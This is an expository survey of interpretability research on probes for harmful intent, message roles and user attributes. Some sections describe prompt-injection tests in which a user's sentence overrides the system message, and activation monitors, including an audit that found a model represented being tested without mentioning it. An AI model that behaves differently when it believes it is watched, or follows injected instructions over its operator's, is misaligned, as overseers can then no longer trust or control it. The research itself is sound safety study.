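In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes on seven language models, ranging from 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained each probe to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones using the last layer's activations at the prompt's final token. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, two safety-testing datasets.

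The researchers first tested the probe on the 20% of the prompts they had held back. Its accuracy, measured across harmful and harmless prompts together, was never below 98.8%.

The next test used three new collections, each with only one kind of prompt. Accuracy is the share of prompts the probe flagged on HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful requests, and the share it did not flag on Dolly, which contains everyday requests. An accuracy of 0% on HarmBench therefore means that the probe classified every harmful prompt as harmless. A probe that never flags anything would also score 0% on HarmBench, and it would score 100% on Dolly.

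The table converts these accuracies into the share of prompts flagged, to make the collections comparable. Each figure is the average across the seven models, with the range in parentheses.

| Harmful training prompts | Accuracy on held-out prompts | Dolly (harmless), flagged | HarmBench (harmful), flagged | AdvBench (harmful), flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2% to 100% | 15.9% (12.4–20.8%) | 21.4% (10.5–30.5%) | 29.4% (12.1–43.4%) |
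| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8% to 99.4% | 7.4% (4.8–11.0%) | 2.9% (0.0–7.5%) | 5.6% (0.4–15.2%) |

On average, the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts than of the harmless ones, whereas a working probe would flag far more of the harmful ones. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench (harmful) than of Dolly (harmless). Probes on larger models did no better. With ForbiddenQuestions, the probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama flagged 7.5% of HarmBench, and the one on the 70-billion-parameter Llama flagged 0.5%.

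Wang and colleagues also tested probes on different layers, using AdvBench as the new data. Even probes on the first layer, where a model has barely begun to combine the words of a prompt, correctly classified 94% to 98% of held-out prompts, so surface properties were probably enough to do well on the held-out test. Probes on a middle layer still failed on AdvBench, flagging only 32% to 46% of it. Base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, gave similar results.

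### Harmless prompts in a familiar form

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers first replaced them with a classifier that only counts single words and word pairs. It scored 84% to 100% on held-out prompts, usually above 95%. This shows that wording alone is nearly enough to pass the test, but not that the probes relied on wording. Some of the words it counts, such as "bomb", are also part of what makes a prompt harmful.

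The second experiment is more direct. The researchers had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrite harmful prompts so that they became harmless but kept their grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Every rewrite is harmless, so accuracy here is the share that the probe passed. It was only 8% to 37%, which means that the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewrites. (The paper's wording sometimes suggests the opposite count, but its next experiment only makes sense with this one.)

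GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench, changing the sentence form but keeping the meaning. The probes classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrased versions as harmless. For the probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, paraphrasing raised the share of AdvBench rewrites classified as harmless from 20.6% to 96.0%.

The rise suggests that the probes relied heavily on sentence form, but the experiment lacks a control because the researchers paraphrased only the harmless rewrites. The probes had already classified most harmful prompts from unfamiliar collections as harmless, so they may do the same with almost anything phrased in an unfamiliar way. Paraphrasing the harmful originals too would show whether the probes still distinguish them from the harmless rewrites. The rewrites are also slightly odd, because the instructions asked for replacements that look or sound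 like the original words, such as "book" for "bomb". A language model could treat some of these as misspellings of the harmful word.

In a final test, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to trigger words, much like the identity words that caused errors in toxicity classifiers. But this prompt also has the same form as "How to make a bomb", so the probes may be responding to the form instead. Separating the two explanations would require testing harmless prompts that have the same form but no alarming words.

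### A probe that kept working

In a 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training a linear probe to detect harmful intent from the layer 20 activations of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples were harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. The shifted test set had 3,850 examples from new datasets, including harmful prompts that looked harmless and harmless ones that looked harmful. The probe's AUC was 1.0 on held-out data and 0.999 on the shifted test set.

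The studies' results could differ partly because they measured success differently. AUC does not depend on the threshold, so if a shift lowered every score by the same amount, a probe could flag no harmful prompts at all and still have an AUC of 1.0. In that case, moving the threshold alone would fix Wang and colleagues' probes.

Their flag rates rule this out. Let *f* be the share of harmless prompts that a probe flags and *t* the share of harmful prompts that it flags. Take a random harmless prompt and a random harmful one. With probability *f* × (1 − *t*), the probe flags the harmless prompt and passes the harmful one, which means that it ranks the pair wrongly. So:

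AUC ≤ 1 − *f*(1 − *t*)

The probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions on the 27-billion-weight Gemma has an *f* of 10.2% on Dolly and a *t* of 0% on HarmBench, so its AUC on these two sets is at most 0.90. None of the 14 probes could have exceeded an AUC of about 0.95 on Dolly paired with either harmful collection, and the actual AUCs may be much lower. These probes did rank prompts worse than the DeepMind team's.

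### The question-mark cue

A better explanation is that the DeepMind team removed cues from its data before training. While looking for SAE latents that separated HarmBench from Alpaca, the team noticed that one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. It checked the prompts and found that only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. The formatting differed in other ways too, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The team standardized the formatting of both datasets before training the probes in its main results.

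The training data also included disguised prompts of both kinds, although the disguises differed from those in the shifted test. A rule based only on alarming words would misclassify these examples, so the data did less to encourage reliance on either of the cues that Wang and colleagues identified.

Sentence form may also have separated Wang and colleagues' training sets, but in the other direction. They too used Alpaca, which they describe as a set of instructions. Their harmful prompts came from ForbiddenQuestions, whose name suggests questions, or from BeaverTailsEval. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) describes the related BeaverTails collection as pairs of questions and answers. The difference in sentence form is an inference, because Wang and colleagues don't count the questions in any of these sets. If it is right, a question was more likely to be harmful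 in their training data, whereas in the DeepMind team's original data a question was always harmless.

A probe that treats questions as a sign of harm should miss the harmful prompts in HarmBench, which are instructions, and flag some of the harmless questions in Dolly. That would explain why most of the probes flagged Dolly more often than HarmBench. A probe that detected harm even weakly would flag HarmBench more often. As with the COVID-19 classifier whose AUC fell below 0.5, a result worse than chance suggests that the probe relies on a property that goes with the opposite label in the new data.

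However, sentence form can't be the only such property. Alpaca contains some questions, and a probe that flagged every question would get those wrong, so it probably couldn't reach 99% on held-out prompts. The probes trained on BeaverTailsEval also flagged AdvBench almost twice as often as Dolly, so they had learned something that still correlated with harm, perhaps the vocabulary of harmful prompts. Prompt length or topic could also have contributed to the reversal.

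The DeepMind result doesn't fully test the cue either. The researchers trained their probe to detect harm using HarmBench, and their new data included AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests. The content and disguises of the harmful prompts changed, but their form may have changed little. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' probes had to generalize from questions to instructions.

The clearest test would be to train the same probe on the data before and after cleaning and compare the two versions on the same new prompts. Neither team reports doing this. Smith and colleagues say only that their linear probe would presumably have learned the cues and transferred less well without the cleaning.

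### Asking the model directly

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the models could recognize harmful prompts by asking three of them to classify each prompt as safe or unsafe. The models labeled 96.5% to 99.8% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench unsafe, and 99.8% to 100% of those in Alpaca and Dolly safe. A probe on Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of the three, had flagged 7.5% of the HarmBench prompts, while the model itself flagged 98.5% when asked.

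The models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which suggests that, of the three possible sources of a mismatch, the problem here is the label. The fix would then be a better probe rather than a better model.

But a model may work out whether a prompt is harmful only when asked, in which case the activations that the probes used need not contain the answer. The DeepMind probe makes this less likely because it worked on prompts that didn't include such a question, though on a different model. Wang and colleagues also didn't report how the models classified the harmless rewrites or the prompts with alarming words. If a model wrongly flags "How to kill a Python process" when asked, relabeling couldn't fix that error.

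### No single latent for harmful intent

The DeepMind team had started the project to find out whether SAE latents are useful. Probes that combined a few latents transferred worse than an ordinary linear probe, although the team had expected them to transfer better because they would have less opportunity to use incidental properties of the training data. The best single latent couldn't separate the training prompts well. Combinations of about 20 latents could, and they also did well on held-out prompts, but their performance fell more than the linear probe's when the data changed. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

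The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the AUC by 0.0018 on held-out prompts and by 0.048 on shifted ones, about 27 times as much. The information that the SAE discards therefore matters little in-distribution but much more on shifted prompts, so testing only on held-out prompts would barely reveal the loss.

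Smith and colleagues offer several explanations:

- Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and the linear probe may work by blending many. The definition may also depend on the values of the people who labeled the prompts, but then it is surprising that the linear probe transferred so well.
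- The model may use the right concepts while the SAE's latents capture them only roughly.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the SAE altogether.
- The SAE may represent cues just as well as it represents the intended concept, so restricting a probe to a few latents doesn't steer it away from the cues.

The team suspects a mixture of these explanations. For someone who wants a latent labeled "harmful intent", a better SAE would help with the second and third. If the first is right, every such label is wrong even on familiar data, because there is nothing for the label to refer to. That differs from a shortcut, which by definition works in-distribution.

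Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that the experiment doesn't test SAEs, because even a perfect decomposition of the activations might not make probes with few latents transfer better. In his view, it tests whether rules built from a few sensible concepts generalize well, which is a question about classification in general. He thinks a fairer test would let people look at the latents and exclude those that represent a cue. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that a large gap still suggests a failure to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs are poor.

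A reader's comment on the same update suggests that the model may have its own concept, which the reader calls "schmarmful intent", that has a correlation of 0.98 with what is labeled harmful in the datasets. A latent for this concept would look correctly labeled. If both concepts apply to half of all prompts, a correlation of 0.98 means that they disagree on 1% of prompts, the same rate as in the earlier example where a shift left a feature no better than chance. The latent would still track the model's own concept exactly, so only its label would be wrong. The reader suggests that the model's concept may be the more useful one to understand for predicting what the model will do.

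The DeepMind team deprioritized SAE research after these and other negative results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues describe a wider move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems they can solve directly.

### A "living room" latent that works only in English

SAEs underperformed on one task, but that result does not show how often they do so. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary methods on 113 classification tasks, on subjects ranging from the grammar of sentences to which sport an athlete plays. When they picked the best method using validation data, having SAE probes among the choices did not help on average, even with few examples or unbalanced classes. SAE probes also did worse than logistic regression when labels were noisy, and they often generalized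 worse on eight tasks with shifted test data, such as translated text or altered names.

The researchers then tested whether the SAE probes failed because some of their latents represented cues, in which case removing those latents should help. They used a language model to rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and kept only the highest-ranked ones. On two of the three tasks they examined, keeping only the top latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift, so cue latents were not the main problem.

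The main problem was that the relevant latents themselves stopped working. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the most relevant latent was described as "mentions of living rooms". Its AUC was 0.99 on English text and 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one.

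This is the closest match so far to the prediction that the comparison with image classifiers is meant to support. The description fit English text almost perfectly, and a reader who saw only English examples had no reason to add "in English". The description was too broad, but the latent hadn't taken a shortcut. The phrase is also simple and contains no value judgment, so this is evidence about how people and models name latents, not about harm in particular.

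Other descriptions were wrong even on familiar text. One latent identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically written description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Its top examples may well have been names of Italian researchers.

Latents can also expose problems in the data, as the question-mark latent did. In a dataset of human- and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent with an AUC of 0.82 that responded mainly to punctuation. The AI-written texts tended to end in a period and the human ones in a space. An ordinary probe revealed the same cue, responding most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. SAEs are therefore a convenient way to find such cues, but not the only one.

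SAE latents may have an advantage where the labels are wrong. In a widely used set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, the combined vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote considerably more often than a probe trained on the original labels did. An SAE is trained without the labels, so it can't learn the labelers' mistakes the way the classifiers trained on offensive-language tweets did.

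### Fifty-five kinds of harm

A single "harm" label covers very different things, and more specific labels might be easier to get right. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained separate probes on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for 55 kinds of harm, including weapons, employment scams and racial hate. They trained each probe on ten harmful prompts of its kind and ten harmless prompts from Alpaca.

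The probes had an average accuracy of 90% on held-out data. The researchers then tested them on new data, using harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless grade-school math problems, and counted a prompt as harmful if any of the 55 probes flagged it. Average accuracy fell to 65%, with large differences between layers. In the middle layers, the combined probes flagged most of the harmful requests, but in the earliest and latest layers they missed too many. On a second model, Qwen2 7B, they missed too many overall.

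The weight vectors of the 55 probes also pointed in nearly the same direction. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their total squared length. If each vector is the sum of a part common to all 55 and an individual part at right angles to it, the common part is more than four times as long as the individual part (√(0.95/0.05) ≈ 4.4).

The researchers conclude that harmfulness occupies a simple, almost one-dimensional space in the model. But all the probes used the same two sources, the harmful collection and Alpaca, so what the probes have in common would also include every consistent difference between those sources. The words that activated the probes most strongly fit this alternative explanation. The top ten for "weapon" and for "data theft" share nine words, including "the", "Fairfield" and "spokesman".

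The direction affects what the model does. When the researchers pushed the activations away from it, the success rate of one known attack on the model's safety training fell from 94% to 50%. A direction that mixes harmfulness with a difference between datasets could also have this effect. After the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations, new probes could still separate the prompts with high accuracy, so one direction doesn't hold all the relevant information.

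More data doesn't settle the matter if the test data comes from the same source. In 2026, Khatri and colleagues trained probes on three much larger collections, again using Llama 3.1 8B. The probes had F1 scores of 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. Some separate safety models hundreds of times larger scored about the same.

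Khatri and colleagues tested each probe only on data from the same collection as its training data, so their results don't show whether the probes would avoid the failures that Wang and colleagues found. The two lower scores are for BeaverTails and AEGIS, where people labeled examples within a single collection as safe or unsafe, so an example's source doesn't reveal its label. The near-perfect scores elsewhere may partly reflect how easy it is to tell two sources apart, though BeaverTails and AEGIS may also have harder cases or less consistent labels.

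### Harmfulness and refusal

A probe trained on typical prompts to detect harm could instead detect that the model is about to refuse, which is a property of the model's behavior rather than of the prompt. Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the probe would match the "harm" label until the model refused something harmless or answered something harmful.

Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a way to tell a model's representation of harmfulness apart from its representation of refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole input, which includes the formatting markers that follow the instruction. At each point, they calculated the average activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it answered.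 Then they checked which average was closer to the activations for harmful requests that the model answered and for harmless ones that it refused.

| Case | Closer group at the end of the instruction | Closer group at the end of the whole input |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Harmful | Answered |
| Harmless request, refused | Harmless | Refused |

The activations vary with harmfulness at the end of the instruction and with refusal a few tokens later. The same probe method could therefore detect either property, depending on which token's activations it reads.

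Another possible explanation for these groupings is that the model might have misjudged the unusual requests by the end of the input, so that the later activations also represent harmfulness, but incorrectly. To test this, the researchers followed harmless requests with a question that told the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although it made the model refuse ordinary requests.

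This is stronger evidence than a high accuracy score, because changing the feature changes the model's answers in the way you would expect from its label. A direction for question marks or formatting alone shouldn't have that effect. But a direction can represent other things along with harmfulness. *HARC* (2026), a later study that uses the same two directions, computes them by subtracting the average activation for 300 everyday prompts from UltraChat from the average for 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench. The result also contains whatever else distinguishes the two collections. Steering with such a direction could change the model's judgment through the part that represents harm, even if the other parts cause errors in a detector based on it.

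Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness activations as a detector. It caught 75% of the harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's safety training, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, caught 17.8%. A feature that only tracked refusal would presumably have missed most of these prompts, since Qwen2 had not refused them. The detector also remained usable after further training had made the models accept harmful requests.

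They found that the harmfulness direction varies between kinds of harm, while the refusal direction is more consistent. This seems to conflict with the single direction that Shah, Angeline and colleagues found. The two studies read the activations at different points, and the 55 probes used every token. The direction these probes share could partly represent refusal or the difference between the data sources. Nobody appears to have compared the two studies' directions in the same model.

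### Monitors in use

Developers already use activations to monitor models, usually alongside other methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for detecting unwanted behavior by the company's models inside the company. Activation probes are the first layer, followed by a model that reviews activity, an investigating agent, further automated investigation and a human response.

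Later monitoring layers that examine only what a probe flags can correct its false positives, such as harmless rewrites, but not its misses. To find those misses, someone has to check a sample of the activity that no probe flagged.

Anthropic is pursuing tools that describe activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces one that consists of two language models. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested without mentioning it.

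Such a tool avoids one weakness of feature labels because it writes a new description for every activation instead of applying one fixed word. A description could mention both violence and surgery, where the label would be only "harm". But the tool is rewarded for how well the activation can be reconstructed from the description, whether or not the description is true. If violence and harm nearly always occur together in the training data, a description that mentions the wrong one may allow almost as good a reconstruction. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they confirmed their audit findings with other methods.

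Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic wants monitors of this kind because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading only their output may catch fewer problems. Anthropic now runs monitors built on tools that put activations into words, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary defense.

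## Internal features labeled "user"

The label "user" on part of a chat model's activations can refer to a role or to a person. The role distinguishes text the user wrote from the developer's instructions, the model's own replies, and any documents or search results in the conversation. The person has attributes, such as age and education, that the model may infer from what they write.

Both meanings matter to someone who examines a model's activations to find out what it is trying to do. Suppose they conclude that the model aims to do what the user wants. If the feature they labeled "user" tracks whichever text comes first, the model may serve someone else when the order changes. If the feature tracks the right text but the model has a false idea of the person, it may pursue wishes the person doesn't have.

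The role of a piece of text is easier to check than its harmfulness. The software that assembles a conversation records where each piece of text came from, so every word has a definite correct role.

### Two shortcuts for telling roles apart

A chat model receives the conversation as one sequence of tokens. The developer's instructions usually come first, in a system message, and the user's message follows. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends. Developers train models to give the system message priority, but a model can do well on tests of this without relying on those tokens.

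Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, first showed this with GPT-3.5, which they fine-tuned to prioritize system messages over user messages. In each test, the system message told the model to refuse certain requests, the user made such a request, and one added sentence lifted the restriction. The model should follow that sentence if the developer wrote it but not if the user did. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% of the time when it was in the system message. Afterwards the figures were 99.8% and 99.2%. Fine-tuning had almost eliminated the effect of who lifted the restriction, probably because only users tried to lift one in the training examples.

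The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B in a simpler setting, where the system message always contains a task and the user's message is only material for that task. The researchers wrote about 2,300 training examples in which the user's message could also be read as a request. In one, the task is to classify whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user's message is a question about what would happen if humans could live forever. The model should respond "hypothetical" rather than answer the question.

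They then tested the models on user messages that tried to replace the system message's task. Fine-tuning raised Llama's success rate on four such tests from at most 10% to between 33% and 90%. To find out whether it had learned the roles, the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples. The swap should change the answers of a model that distinguishes roles, but the answers stayed largely the same. The model had learned to carry out certain kinds of task, whether they came from the system or the user message. For instance, it obeyed a user's request for a grammar check, which resembled the tasks in the system messages it was trained on.

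When the researchers added swapped examples to the training data, success on the four tests rose to between 72% and 96%. But in all these examples the task came at the start of the system message, while developers often begin with general remarks. When the researchers put sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the task, the model's success rate on a password-checking test fell from 100% to below 50%. On another test, similar sentences lowered success much less when they came after the task.

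The meaning of the added sentences might have distracted the model, so the researchers also tried two changes that added no meaningful text. They inserted empty tokens before the task and, separately, altered the text's position IDs, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. As with the added sentences, the farther the task appeared to be from the start, the less the model treated it as an instruction.

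Training on examples with filler before the task reduced this second shortcut too. Wang and colleagues doubt that such patching will ever be complete, since new shortcuts will probably emerge in any training data. The first patch may only have made the second shortcut visible, or it may have strengthened it, as balancing one cue strengthened another in some vision experiments.

### A stronger marker

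Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on these cues because the markers are a weak signal. Few pretraining texts contain the markers, whereas language models already have strong mechanisms for recognizing the start of a text. Training the markers' representations helped little, so the researchers strengthened the difference between the roles at every token. If the last system token has position ID *k*, the first user token normally has *k* + 1. The researchers gave it *k* + 1 + *d* instead, with *d* set to 256 or 512, and kept the order within each message.

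On the two tests where ordinary fine-tuning had done worst, the gap in position IDs raised Llama's success rate from 33% to 62% on one and from 33% to 37% on the other. Gemma's rose from 70% to 92% and from 37% to 50%. Llama's rate fell from 90% to 85% on one of the easier tests. The gap also reduced the reliance on closeness to the start and hardly affected accuracy on ordinary inputs. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a related method, which gives a token a different initial representation depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data.

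A model trained this way still relies on a surface property of its input, but the developer's software adds that property to every conversation, so it always matches the role as long as the software works. Nobody can add such a marker to harmful text, so this remedy can be used for "user" as a role but not for most value-laden labels.

These experiments measured answers, so, as with the bird classifiers, they can't show what the models represented.

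### Conflicting instructions in newer models

Position still affects which instructions newer models follow, though not always in the same direction. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models harmless but incompatible instructions, such as two ways of capitalizing the names in a data file. They kept the wording fixed and changed only how each instruction reached the model. They used code to score almost 1.9 million replies.

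When two conflicting lines were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed one of them followed the first. When the lines were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. The next table leaves out replies that followed neither line. Its first column of figures covers lines from the user, a tool or the model's saved notes. In the second, the first line is in the system message and comes from the operator, the business running the model, while the later, conflicting line comes from one of those other sources.

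| Model family | Later line wins | Operator's earlier line wins |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69% to 89% | 6% to 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% to 81% | 12% to 42% |
| gpt-oss | 51% to 58% | 63% to 76% |

The models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned favored the start of the text, while most of the Qwen models favored the later message. Favoring the later message can make sense when it corrects an earlier one, but it can also let a user's passing remark override the operator's policy. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank developers above users, and it was the only family that usually followed the operator over the user. Its chat format also differs, so the training may not fully explain this.

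In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the operator's line less often when it was in the real system message than when it was in a user message labeled as the operator's policy, by 6 to 49 percentage points. This drop may reflect the line's position rather than the system role, because the chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system message, so moving the line changed its place relative to them. No model showed the drop in formatting tasks, which offered no tools for the task.

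### A feature for "not mine"

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent roles internally by placing the same text in an assistant, user or system message (*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*). They used 150 neutral descriptions with no "I" or "you", so neither topic nor style could reveal the role. For each layer, they divided the distance between the activations for the user and system versions by the average distance from the assistant version to those two. A small ratio means that the model represents user and system messages almost alike and its own messages differently.

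Of the 25 open-weight models tested, 13 internally distinguished their own messages from others. When asked who had written the text, seven of those 13 recognized their own messages, and none of the other 12 did.

The researchers then edited the activations in six of the seven models, using eight directions per layer. When they changed the activations on a model's own message to match those of a user message along these directions, the model claimed the message as its own at most 7% of the time. The reverse edit made models claim user messages, though the size of the effect varied widely. The edits also changed several models' moves as predicted in a guessing game where the right move depends on who wrote an earlier message. The edited models could still report the last number in the text, so the edits hadn't simply damaged their ability to read it.

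These directions could still depend on formatting, because some chat formats add more than a role name to the assistant's messages. Qwen3.8-27B's format inserts an empty block where its reasoning would go. The model's own messages were distinguishable at all 64 layers with this block but at only 9 without it. Removing the block also lowered the probability that the model attributed the messages to itself from 0.79 to 0.10. In this mode, the feature depended mostly on formatting that normally accompanies the assistant's messages.

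But when the same model reasoned before answering, it still recognized 63% of its messages without the block. Hiding the extra formatting in the two gpt-oss models lowered their rates only from 77% to 61% and from 97% to 94%. Two other models distinguished their own messages even though their formats add nothing extra. So the representation of roles generally depends on more than surface format, though in one model it depended almost entirely on format when the model answered without reasoning.

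The finding also suggests a way to mislabel a "user" feature. After the first layer of Qwen3.8-27B, the ratio of distances is 0.26. Suppose that the assistant version of a text lies at distance 1 from both other versions, which lie 0.26 apart. A probe that scores activations along the line from assistant to user gives assistant text 0 and user text 1. It gives system text:

1 − 0.26²/2 = 0.97

If researchers trained this probe only on user and assistant messages, it could pass every held-out test while also labeling system messages "user", in which case "not mine" would be an accurate label. Including some system messages in the sample would expose the mistake.

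A feature's meaning can also depend on whose turn it is. *Slot Machines* (2026) examines conversations in which user and assistant take turns describing things. One part of the activations represents things the current speaker mentioned earlier. Someone who looked only at user turns could label this part "mentioned by the user", but that label would be wrong throughout the assistant's turns, when the part represents things the assistant mentioned.

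A text's style can also outweigh its role markers. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes on identical text placed in different roles. They found that models still internally represent text written like a user's as the user's when the markers assign it to another source. This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, whose neutral texts gave the models no stylistic cues. A test of a role feature therefore needs texts whose style and markers indicate different roles.

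### Probes for age, gender, education and class

The best-known evidence about features that represent the person behind the messages comes from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024). They wanted to show people what a chatbot assumes about them. Few real conversations come labeled with the user's age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat write 13,900 conversations involving users who were assigned one of these attributes.

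They ran each conversation through the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is". Probes on the activations at the end of that sentence identified the assigned attribute in 94% to 98% of held-out conversations. Accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which the researchers took as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text.

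They also trained probes on the activations at the end of the user's last message and added the probes' directions to the activations while the model answered. They asked 30 questions per attribute and had GPT-4 judge which of two answers better suited one kind of user than another, such as an older user rather than a teenager. GPT-4's choice matched the added direction 93% to 100% of the time. When they added the direction for low socioeconomic status, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

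Nineteen people then tried a dashboard showing the probes' output. It was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns. Across all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). The volunteers were mostly highly educated students and researchers, and the sample is too small to show much about why accuracy was lower than on the written conversations.

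Some of the probe's errors were still informative about the model. One man saw the dashboard classify him as female while the chatbot was recommending dresses. "The gender that the model assumes" would have been a more accurate label there than "user's gender", and it is more useful for predicting what the model will do. It needs a different test, because comparing the probe's output with the person's true gender doesn't show whether the label is correct.

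### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of the probes' accuracy a much simpler method could match. He trained classifiers on the same conversations using only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, with no language model.

| Attribute | Wording alone | Probe after the added sentence | Probe at the end of the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
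| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The wording predicts each attribute about as well as the activations do. Probe accuracy may therefore rise with depth only because deeper layers make the same verbal cues easier for a linear probe to use. The cues are there by design, since the models that wrote the conversations were told to reflect the attribute. This doesn't show that Llama lacks a representation of its user, as Garg points out, but the scores don't show that it has one either.

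He proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the best score that some restricted information allows, such as word counts. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The distance between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose two probes both score 0.6. The first has a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9, so it has recovered 0.1 of the 0.4 headroom, or 25%. The second has a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.65, so it has recovered 0.5 of 0.55, or 91%. The second score is much better evidence that the model computes something beyond the simple cues. The gender probe has only 0.08 of headroom even with the ceiling set to 1, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in its score can change the share recovered a lot.

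The ceiling also affects how to interpret a distribution shift. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated studies. Each network saw every study's result and sampling error, but had to infer how much the true effects differed between studies. He then probed for the total weight of evidence, which depends on this hidden variation. The scores are *R*², the share of the quantity's variance that a prediction explains.

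| | Floor | Probe | Ceiling | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.63/0.81 = 78% |
| After the shift | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.31/0.38 = 82% |

Sampling error dominated the new data, so even a perfect method could have recovered much less about the hidden variation than before. The probe's score fell by more than a third, but the activations still contained about the same share of the available information, so the drop doesn't show that the feature stopped matching its label. The networks' own predictions got much worse, so a model can retain that share and still cope badly with a shift.

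A falling score doesn't prove that a probe learned a shortcut, because the model itself may misclassify the new prompts. That is unlikely for the probes that missed harmful prompts, since the models classified nearly all of those prompts correctly when asked.

A shift can also make a probe's success more convincing if wording alone no longer predicts the answer. Garg reexamined earlier probes that separate true statements from false ones. Within a dataset of number comparisons, a classifier that used only wording was right 97% to 99% of the time, so a good probe score there means little. On Spanish–English translations, the same classifier's accuracy fell to 49%, no better than guessing, while the published probes still reached 97%. The probes' accuracy also depended on their training data. A probe trained only on statements about cities was right about their negated versions 75% of the time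 in one model and 37% in a larger one. Probes trained on both the original and negated city statements reached 96% to 99% on negated translations.

For user attributes, Garg could test only the baseline, a wording classifier, on a new distribution. He trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama 2 Chat, where it scored 0.88 for age, 0.90 for socioeconomic status and 0.76 for gender. He concludes that the classifier relies partly on the writing model's style. The results for age and socioeconomic status fit this conclusion, since classifiers trained on Llama's own conversations scored higher (0.93 and 0.97). For gender, the classifier trained on Llama's conversations scored only 0.77, so those conversations may have contained fewer clues to the user's gender.

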